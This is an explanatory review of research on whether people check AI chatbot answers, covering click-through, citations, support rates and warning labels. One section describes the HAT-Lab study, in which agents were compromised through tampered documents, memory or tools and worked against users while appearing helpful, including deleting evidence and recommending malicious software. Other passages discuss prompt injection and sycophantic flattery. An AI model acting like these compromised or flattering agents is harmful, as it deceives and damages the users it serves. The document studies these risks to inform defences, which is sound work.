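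People who consulted other AI tools scored higher, and Yazan and colleagues recommend the practice, but the higher scores look more like a difference between people than a benefit of the second opinion. People who generally used more AI tools were more accurate than people who used fewer, but the same person did no better on the questions where they used more. The association was also clear only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, which is when a check matters most, consulting other AI tools or ordinary pages did not reliably predict a correct answer, but knowing more about how chatbots work and trusting them less did.

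About half the participants in the experiment saw a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They checked about as often as the others, but their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were roughly twice as high. Their accuracy was not measurably lower, perhaps because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often picked another wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained their decisions. The effect on agreement is plausible but not firmly established, because the researchers tested many effects and this one passed the usual statistical threshold by a modest margin.

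Participants in this experiment probably checked more than people do in daily life. They knew that software was recording their visits, and every answer had a search button below it. Most people who began the survey quit when they learned that they had to install an extension, and those who stayed may check differently from the public.

### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked its links, 37% said they sometimes did, and 28% said they rarely or never did.

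These survey responses seem hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data, although the Reuters Institute calls the two broadly consistent. Even if the people who say they "always or often" click did so for only a quarter of the AI answers they saw, and everyone else never clicked, about 8% of answers would lead to a click on a source, eight times Pew's figure. This assumes that everyone saw the same number of answers.

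In an Ipsos study for AOP, a trade body for British publishers, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. Reeves argues the case of publishers, who lose income when readers do not click, but even these stated intentions are far above the 1% in Pew's records.

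| Source | What it counts | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to result pages with a summary | Browsing records | 1% led to a cited source |
| Agarwal and Sen | Conversations in AI Mode | Browsing records | 30% led to an outside website |
| Yazan and colleagues | Ordinary web pages opened during the task | Browsing records | 1% were links from the chatbot |
| Reuters Institute | People who had seen AI search answers | Memory | 33% always or often click |
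| Reeves | ChatGPT users | Stated intention | 26% would click a media link |

Some of the gap between records and surveys probably arises because people forget what they did, or overstate how often they open sources because it sounds responsible. But the figures could differ even if everyone answered accurately, because surveys count each person once and browsing records count every visit, which gives heavy users more weight. For example, if one person sees 10 AI answers in a month and opens a source for five of them, while another sees 190 and opens a source for one, then half of these people often click, but the records show clicks on only six of 200 answers, or 3%.

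Who is counted matters just as much within a single survey. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. Press Gazette reports the chatbot figure from the same research as 42%. Both can be right, because the 4% is a share of all respondents and the 42% is a share of the small group who get news from chatbots.

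For a product that relies on citations as a safeguard, the share of answers whose sources users open is a more useful measure than the share of users who open sources, because errors can get through in any answer that goes unchecked. A survey in which a third of users "often" click is little help in estimating the share of answers checked.

### What a click shows

Even an accurate count of clicks is a poor measure of verification, because people open sources for other reasons. Among people who click through from chatbots to news, 51% told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail, the main reason given, though they were more likely than users of search or social media to say they wanted to verify the news.

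In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This suggests that doubt is not the main reason people click. People who trust the answers may be following up a topic that interests them. They may also have come to trust the answers because they had opened the sources and found that they matched.

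A reader who clicks a citation to check a claim has only attempted to verify it, and the record ends at the click, before they have found the relevant passage. A reader who compared every figure would leave the same record as one who saw a familiar logo and closed the tab.

Click records also miss checks that people make without clicking a link. For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a news and technology research organisation, interviewed weekly chatbot users in the United States and India and watched them use chatbots on a shared screen. Their most common way to verify an answer was to compare it with a second chatbot's. Others used a search engine or asked someone they trusted. Many judged the answer by the names of the websites it cited, which they found by looking over the list of sources or hovering over the links. A few opened the links and compared the text. The interviews cannot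 show how common each habit is among chatbot users overall, but they fit the finding by Yazan and colleagues that people who check rarely start from the citation.

Users who judge a source only by the website's name can catch some problems, such as medical advice based on a shop's advertising. They cannot catch a false claim that cites a respectable page, because they would have to read the page to see that it doesn't support the claim.

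The interviewees checked mainly when a lot depended on the answer or when it contradicted what they already believed. For questions about legal rights or procedures, for example, they turned to government or law firm websites, which is sensible and consistent with the cost rule. Checking answers that contradict one's beliefs is a weaker defence, because it misses errors that fit one's expectations. If an email assistant reports that a regular supplier has sent this month's invoice, the user has no reason to be surprised, yet a forged invoice would produce the same summary. The user could open the original email with one click, but some of CNTI's interviewees, including an American who said "you can always double check if you want to", saw no need to use such links because they were available.

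## What does a citation do to trust when nobody opens it?

Most people see the links in an AI answer but don't open them. A few small numbers or website names can make an answer look researched, and readers may trust it more for that reason alone. A citation deserves that trust only if the page exists, is reliable, and supports the sentence next to the link.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant how long her passport must remain valid after a trip. It answers "three months" and links to the immigration service of the country she is visiting. The link works, and the source is reliable because that service applies the rule. But the rule on the page is six months, so the citation doesn't support the answer. A citation can also support the answer while its source is unreliable, as when an email assistant accurately summarises a forged invoice and links to it.

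Software can check whether a cited page exists by requesting it, which would catch invented references like those for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. Checking whether the page supports the claim requires reading it, and checking whether the page is reliable usually requires outside knowledge. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated, so a reader who opens a citation to check an AI system's answer may be checking it against other AI-generated text. The 16% is not a rate of false sources, because AI-written pages can be accurate and the program can misclassify pages.

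### Trust in answers with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are unrelated to the answer. In March 2024 they recruited 303 people online, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Every answer came with no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. For 110 people, the links were the top Google results for the text of the answer. For another 87, the software picked links at random from those it had found for other people's questions. Each citation was shown as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it. After each answer, they rated their trust on a slider from 1 to 10.

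Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. A gain of about 0.4 points is small, roughly a sixth of the ratings' standard deviation, but a product can get it on every answer by adding one link.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is weak. They estimated that having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27, which left trust about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. With about 870 ratings in one group and 1,064 in the other, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly a quarter of the time. The analysis also treats the ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

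The design of the experiment supports the conclusion better than the estimate does. In about 90% of the answers with citations, participants never moved the mouse over one. Random and relevant citations looked the same in those answers, so they should have had the same effect on trust. The lower ratings for random citations must come from the few answers that people checked, from lasting suspicion after a check, or from chance differences between the groups. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, but that drop is too small, and affects too few answers, to account for most of the gap. People who had checked a random citation also did not trust the following answers any less. Chance differences between the groups therefore probably explain much of the gap.

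Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, and they checked citations in 193 of 1,976 answers. Checking meant only moving the mouse over the citation number. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, and checked answers with random citations were trusted no more than answers without citations.

The participants chose what to check, so the results don't show that checking removes unearned trust. Someone who finds an answer odd is likely to look at its source and give it a low rating, but would have rated it low anyway. Some people are also more suspicious than others, so they check more and trust less throughout. Ding and colleagues themselves start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to refrain from monitoring them, which implies that doubt leads to checking. To find out how checking affects trust, researchers would have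 to randomly assign who opens the sources.

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

The participants asked their own questions, and the experiment did not compare trust in right and wrong answers, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which the researchers knew the correct answers.

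In the first, 16 people each worked on three questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in nine of those the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. The participants then tried the questions again, with suggestions for follow-up requests such as asking for sources. Over both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One question was about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake after looking at the sources.

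Sixteen people are too few to measure the effect of sources, so the researchers used this study to choose what to test on a larger group. In the second study, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a prepared response from a fictional AI model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses had an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and some had three links. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web. The table shows how often their final answer matched Theta's, which is the study's main measure of reliance.

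| What Theta's response contained | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. That benefit nearly disappears in the bottom row, which combines an explanation with sources and is closest to what AI products usually show. People accepted wrong answers presented this way almost as often as wrong answers with neither. Agreement with wrong answers that had neither was probably high because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had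 answered correctly.

Some explanations also contradicted themselves, which readers could notice without opening anything. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this. People agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in text the researchers had generated, so the three questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

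### Why trust can rise while reliance falls

Citations raised trust in one experiment and reduced reliance on wrong answers in the other. These results are compatible because trust and reliance are different measures, and in the second experiment they moved in opposite directions. When Kim and colleagues added sources to wrong answers without explanations, agreement fell by 10 points, but participants' confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer also rose, from 2.81 to 3.90. Some of the confident participants had presumably opened a link and corrected the mistake. Others may have felt more confident just because there were links, since 189 of the 308 never opened one.

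The links also differed in quality. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of finding the right answer, which a random link does not offer. Blanchard and colleagues argue that sources help because they make an answer easier to verify, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

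The rule for when a check is worth making (*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*) helps to separate these effects. A good link lowers *c*, the effort of checking, because the user does not have to search for a source. It also raises *d*, the chance that the check finds the error. But if the link makes the answer look sound, the user lowers their estimate of *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong, and a check seems less worthwhile. A link to an irrelevant page has only this last effect. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

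When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source still usually answered incorrectly, even though the pages they visited were probably relevant and accurate. They answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for participants who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between checked and unchecked answers in the trust experiment.

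### Preferences for answers with more citations

People who compare two answers often favour the one with more citations. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a public website where visitors asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side, and voted for the one they preferred. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

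They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. It estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B as

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub> + *βx*)).

Here *s* is the general strength of each system, *x* is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature, such as the number of citations, and *β* is the weight of that feature. The number of citations had a weight of 0.209, so between two equally strong systems, an answer one unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the votes. Length had a larger weight, 0.334, so an answer one unit ahead in length would win about 58%.

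Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page it cited. Citations that supported their claims had almost the same weight (0.29) as irrelevant ones (0.27). A response with one more unit of either would win about 57% of the votes. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and thorough answers may win votes for their thoroughness while also containing more citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" group also includes claims that go only slightly beyond the cited page. But if voters had regularly opened the sources and voted against answers with bad ones, supporting citations should have done much better than irrelevant ones. The reliability of the sources also seems to have mattered little. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined the subset of these votes in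 which both answers cited news outlets, and found no detectable effect from the outlets' quality or political leaning. The number of citations had no clear effect in that subset either, so the preference for more citations does not hold everywhere.

Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature behave differently. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform for scientific questions, voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations and were swayed less by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons, controlling for answer length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second, much smaller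 set of comparisons, experts also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list.

Expertise probably explains some of the contrast with the general public, but the researchers also had a different task: they had been recruited to judge answers and had access to the cited papers. They could see some of what they penalised, such as a number with no matching reference, without opening a source.

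Knowing the subject also makes it easier to notice a citation that does not fit. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people who held or were working towards a doctorate ask You.com, Copilot or Perplexity questions from their own fields. All 21 noticed sources that did not support the text. But they were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which encourages scrutiny, and one described their usual practice as "I'll just see that there is a source", with no attempt to verify it.

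The same participants asked about public controversies, such as whether zoos should exist. They opened an average of 0.48 sources when the question was worded to match their own opinion, and 1.72 when it was worded against their opinion. Some of CNTI's interviewees likewise described checking answers that contradict their beliefs. The systems often argued only the side that the question implied, so participants had little to disagree with when the question matched their opinion. One participant complained that an answer had agreed with the question although its sources covered both sides.

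### How often the page supports the claim

Trusting citations without opening them would do little harm if nearly all supported their claims. Recent measurements suggest that the leading systems now rarely link to nonexistent pages but often link to pages that don't contain the claimed information.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports with citations. They then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of support. Of every 100 citations it gave, about 99 had a working link, 96 led to a page on the right topic and 77 led to a page that supported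 the claim, so around 19 would look right at a glance but fail a careful reading. For GPT-5.4 the figure was about 46.

When the researchers raised the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than 90% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. A report that looks more thoroughly researched may therefore have weaker citations.

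The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been for only some of them. An AI judge also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of expert-level research tasks on which citation accuracy was much higher, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, with tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

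Tests on artificial tasks may also differ from what people see every day. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to newer models. Only 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were invented. Between 30% and 46% of all claims were supported by the citation directly after them. This figure is not comparable with the others because the total includes claims with no citation after them.

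Many of the remaining claims had support in another link in the same answer or in a page the chatbot had found but not cited. But at least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page it had found. The researchers used AI judges here too, and human annotators agreed with them in 93% of the sampled cases.

| Source | What it counts | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims in research reports by 11 leading models | 39–77% |
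| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Cited claims in expert-level research tasks | 78–94% |
| Amani and colleagues | All claims, cited or not, in chatbot answers that used web search | 30–46% by the citation directly after the claim |

Support from a cited source is a sign that a claim is accurate, but a far from perfect one. One of the experts Venkit and colleagues watched recognised a statement as true but could not find it in the cited source. Amani and colleagues had an AI judge rate the accuracy of claims on a scale up to 5. In ChatGPT's answers, claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 3.47, while claims with no support anywhere averaged 2.84.

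A reader who accepts a report with 20 cited claims would accept about five that the cited pages don't support if the support rate is 77%, and about ten if it is 48%. Testing whether the links work would find at most one or two bad citations.

An unopened link should raise a reader's trust only to the extent that supported claims have links more often than unsupported ones. If a system attaches a link to 95% of its supported claims and 60% of its unsupported ones, the presence of a link is modest evidence of support. If it attaches one to 95% of both, the link is no evidence until someone reads the page. An attacker who controls an answer through prompt injection can give every false claim a working link to a respectable website.

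## Do warnings about AI change what people do?

A link can raise trust in an answer that nobody has checked. Many AI products also show a warning meant to lower that trust, usually a short line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning is easy to add, but the same text appears under right and wrong answers alike. It therefore gives users who take it seriously a reason to doubt every answer a little, without helping them decide which ones to check.

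### The standing notice

General warnings about AI had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. That finding rests on only three of the 18 studies in their table. In one, Bo and colleagues found that a disclaimer could make people rely less on an AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The other two tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning.

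Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions and asked them to choose between two diagnoses for each. The students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the diagnosis they had not chosen, and could change their answer. Students who saw a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes with the feedback changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

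The result is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. The data are consistent with a warning that cut changes of diagnosis from 15% to about 8% or one that doubled them to about 32%. The students rejected the AI's advice about 85% of the time, so there was little misplaced trust for a warning to remove. Kiyak and colleagues suspect that the AI's credibility was already close to its minimum. Changing a diagnosis also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers wrote each case to show signs of both conditions. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who had seen the warning explained their disagreement with the AI more often (60% versus 51%), but the difference could be due to chance.

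*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) used deliberately misleading AI text. In the first of two experiments, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article, written mainly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics. This is the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. A control group read about a retired radio host instead. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the theory.

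The article moved people towards the theory by a similar amount whether its byline named ChatGPT or a human author. One group saw ChatGPT's standard notice after reading, which had no detectable effect on their trust in AI-generated text or on how far the article swayed them. ChatGPT itself keeps the notice on the screen instead of showing it once at the end, but the notice is also much easier to overlook there than as a separate statement in a survey.

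### Doubting the source and believing the claim

Before reading the article, another group in the same experiment read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and produce false claims. This warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article swayed them about as much as it swayed people who had read no warning. In Blanchard and colleagues' terms, the passage raised skepticism but did not change reliance. Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants knew too little economics to find the article's flaws.

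The second experiment, with 620 new participants, used a longer passage and an article full of invented experts and statistics. Trust fell again. The article's influence may also have fallen slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A 77-word correction shown after the article did reduce its influence. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. When readers saw both the passage and the correction, their opinions were no longer distinguishable from those of people who had never seen the misleading arguments. In a direct comparison, the correction alone did not clearly beat the passage alone, so the evidence is strongest for using both.

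Such a correction, like a browser's phishing warning, appears only after somebody has found the problem. General distrust, by contrast, applies to true and false claims alike. Spearing and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated both true and false headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a dispute from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

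One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the conversation throughout. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. A more explicit one added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The mildest label had no detectable effect on any measure, perhaps because people already knew what they were talking to. This is a problem for lawmakers' recent proposals on social uses of AI, which concentrate on this disclosure. The two explicit labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made them rate it as less objective. The largest of these effects was 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who saw the label would report less trust than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

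None of the labels reliably changed whether people thought they were in the right or whether they meant to apologise or make amends, the outcomes Ibrahim and colleagues cared about most. They describe this as a gap between how people perceive the AI and how it influences them.

The evidence for that gap is weaker than the paper's title implies. The strongest label lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers decided in advance to call an outcome unaffected only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. People's belief that they were in the right doesn't meet that standard, because the data allow for an improvement of about 0.2 with either explicit label. The finding on making amends is firmer,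 at least for the strongest label, where the data rule out an improvement of even 0.1. It is safer to conclude that labels have at most a small effect on people's views of their own conduct than that they have none. The experiment also had no chatbot that pushed back, so it can't show how much influence a label could have removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. The labels did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may influence people more through that feeling than through how accurate they think the chatbot is. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves, so they may not think a general statement about "you" applies to them.

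The explicit labels made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, by O'Donnell, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says that dropping medical disclaimers may be one way for AI companies to win trust as they compete for users. He expects people to worry less about false medical advice as a result. The experiments on standing notices give little reason to think those disclaimers protected many people, but the experiments tested different notices, mostly on other subjects.

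### Intending to check

A warning can also tell people to check the answer. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or public services and one about poor sleep. Half saw screenshots that also included a row of source labels and a short message saying that the answer might be incomplete and recommending checking authoritative sources or asking a professional.

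People who saw these additions reported a stronger intention to check (4.72 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.41 in the other group) but about the same intention to follow the advice. After each set of questions, participants could open a panel with more information about sources, and 42% of the group with the additions did so at least once, compared with 27% of the others. However, the group with the additions also had a larger share of people with a college education (30% against 14%). After adjusting for this and other characteristics, the researchers could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference in panel use.

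Opening the panel was also an easy test of whether people check, because it took one tap, kept the participant inside the survey, and came just after questions about whether they intended to check. The answers in the screenshots were cautious and contained no errors, so the trial can't show whether the additions help people catch mistakes. Yu and colleagues tested the message and the labels together, so it is unclear which made the difference. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and did not refer to real pages, so a product that copied them would appear to offer sources without providing any.

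Self-reports about warnings need particular caution. In this trial, 15 of the 100 people whose screenshots had no source prompt said they had noticed one. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short advisory texts and say how much the disclaimer had influenced them. People who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, only slightly below the 3.40 from people who had seen one in bold type. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect. Because the sample was small and people gave medium scores even when there was no disclaimer, the study provides very little evidence about where a warning should go.

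### Three warnings against a compromised agent

The warnings discussed so far concerned wrong, one-sided or flattering text. Li and colleagues' experiment with secretly compromised agents is closer to a security problem, and it compared three kinds of warning. The researchers built HAT-Lab, a platform where people work with AI agents in realistic simulated settings, including a working email client. The 303 participants were experienced users, and 87% used AI frequently or every day.

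Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with a document the agent relied on, its memory or one of its tools. The agent then worked against the user while appearing to do the job. In test runs, the attacks succeeded almost 99% of the time.

Each participant saw one of these warnings:

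- **One-time notice:** a disclaimer at the start of the experiment, much like a cookie banner.
- **Persistent reminder:** an icon and a short warning next to every response from the agent.
- **Interrupting alert:** a dialog that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped the work until the user acknowledged it.

On each task's questionnaire, participants reported whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. They answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6% of cases with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could describe the attack correctly, only 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The one-time notice failed mostly because only 24% of the people who received it noticed it.

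These percentages appear to count task attempts, not people. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once across their three tasks.

The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The table gives the share of attempts in which people noticed something questionable.

| Task | One-time notice | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
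| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by the time and effort a user must spend to check each item. Someone who stops to look over a letter can spot an oddly spelled word within seconds. To detect a manipulated fare, she would have to look up the real price, and to judge an email, she would have to find out whether it was authentic. They conclude that a warning should interrupt people and give them something easy to check.

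This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary how much effort checking took within a task. The tasks also differed in how visible the attack was. The email agent deleted the evidence, so a suspicious user might have found nothing however long she searched. In that case, the low figure reflects the small chance of finding the problem as much as the effort of looking for it.

### How far the HAT-Lab results can be trusted

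The paper reports that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The tables are probably right, because 60 people doing three tasks each would make 180 attempts, and the reported 20.0% and 25.0% are exactly 36 and 45 of those. Groups of 103 and 99 people doing three tasks each could not produce either percentage.

Equal random assignment would almost never put three times as many people in one group as in each of the others. The researchers may have planned the unequal groups, or they may have recruited many of the 183 at another time. If they recruited at different times, some of the difference between the notice and the other warnings could come from who took part.

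Smaller groups also make the detailed results less certain. About 20 people with the alert did each task, so 50%, 40% and 15% correspond to ten, eight and three people. The reminder and the alert differed by nine attempts out of 180, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. HAT-Lab gives fairly good evidence that a reminder or an alert works better than a notice shown once, but weak evidence that interrupting people works better than reminding them.

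The study also lacked two comparisons. No group worked without a warning, so the 8.6% is not a true baseline, although it is close to one because three quarters of people missed the notice. Every task also included an attack, so it is unknown how often people with a reminder or an alert would have reported something odd about an agent that was not under attack. A warning could also encourage people to answer "unsure" whether or not anything was wrong. If participants resembled the older adults in Yu's trial, 15% of whom remembered a prompt that wasn't there, much of the apparent noticing could be false alarms. The share who could describe the attack is a better measure because it excludes vague suspicions.

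Participants may also have known about the attacks by the time they gave later answers. In the sample questionnaire for the cover letter task, participants first say whether they noticed anything unusual, then read a description of the manipulation and say how serious it is. Anyone who answered a questionnaire like this for one task had good reason to look for an attack in the next, so detection in ordinary use could be even lower.

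The alert differed from the reminder in content as well as in how it interrupted people, because it appeared at the suspicious output and so showed them where to look. Its value in a real product would depend on how well software can recognise such output. Take the earlier example of 2,000 outgoing emails, one of them harmful, and suppose that a detector flags 90% of harmful emails and 1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 21 emails, each with roughly a 4% chance of being harmful, compared with 0.05% for an email picked at random. If the possible loss is $200 and a check finds half of all problems, checking a flagged email would save about $4.30 on average, compared with five cents for a randomly picked email. Either check would use ten cents of the user's time.

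Even so, about 20 of the 21 alerts would be false, and people would learn to ignore them, as they did with certificate warnings. HAT-Lab's participants had no such history of false alarms, yet they reported nothing questionable in three quarters of their attempts with the alert. The published rates do not show how many of those who noticed something stopped the agent or corrected its work.

### Technical experts

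People with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed fewer attacks than other participants with each of the three warnings. The rates were 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts focus on the quality of the agent's output and assume the agent is working properly.

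The gap between professionals and other users is in the same direction in all three groups, but it is small. With the groups pooled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The most dramatic figure comes from a programming task in which none of the professionals noticed that the agent had recommended malicious software, compared with 8.1% of other users. These percentages fit groups of about 22 professionals and 37 others, so the difference is three people. The researchers also reserved the programming and medical tasks for people with relevant backgrounds, so professionals did a different mix of tasks, and their lower overall rates may partly reflect harder attacks.

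The result for education is stronger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for people with less education. That comparison also does not account for who did which tasks. Designers have good reason not to count on technical users to catch what others miss, although the evidence does not establish that expertise makes people worse at noticing attacks.

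People's opinions of their own carefulness were also a poor guide to whether they noticed attacks. Three quarters of participants said before the experiment that they often or always double-check AI output. In one analysis, those who said so noticed 8.3% of attacks, compared with 8.2% for those who reported checking less often. A student who did check described looking at only the first few results to see whether they matched, and said "if they did I trusted the bot".

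Another analysis, which compares the 85 people who noticed at least one attack with the 218 who noticed none, suggests the opposite. Those who noticed an attack had described themselves as slightly more vigilant. The paper's text gives a p-value of .045 for this difference and its table gives .054, which fall on either side of the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. People who noticed an attack had also started with less trust in AI, and 81% of them had run into or heard of problems with it, compared with 65% of the others. The p-values for these two differences also vary between the text and the table, but both differences are significant either way.

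### Warnings that reassure

Some participants took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. People who were given the reminder or the alert but missed the attacks often said they trusted AI more by the end. One IT professional who missed the attack said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". One of Todkar's respondents felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

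The warnings may not be the only reason trust rose among participants who missed the attack. As far as they knew, they had just completed three tasks with a capable assistant, so their trust might have risen anyway. The study had no group without warnings to test this. Still, participants mentioned the alerts when explaining their trust. It is reasonable to feel safer with a warning system that works, but AI warnings give people the same reassurance whether or not they detect anything.

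In Li and colleagues' study, people with the alert found the experience the most pleasant, but the high score came from those who missed the attacks despite the alert. They rated the experience 4.59 out of 5, while people who noticed an attack rated it 3.96, about the same as with the other warnings. Li and colleagues infer that users value an interruption as a safeguard, but these figures suggest a less encouraging interpretation. A company that judged its warnings by customer satisfaction could easily keep one that reassures users without helping them.

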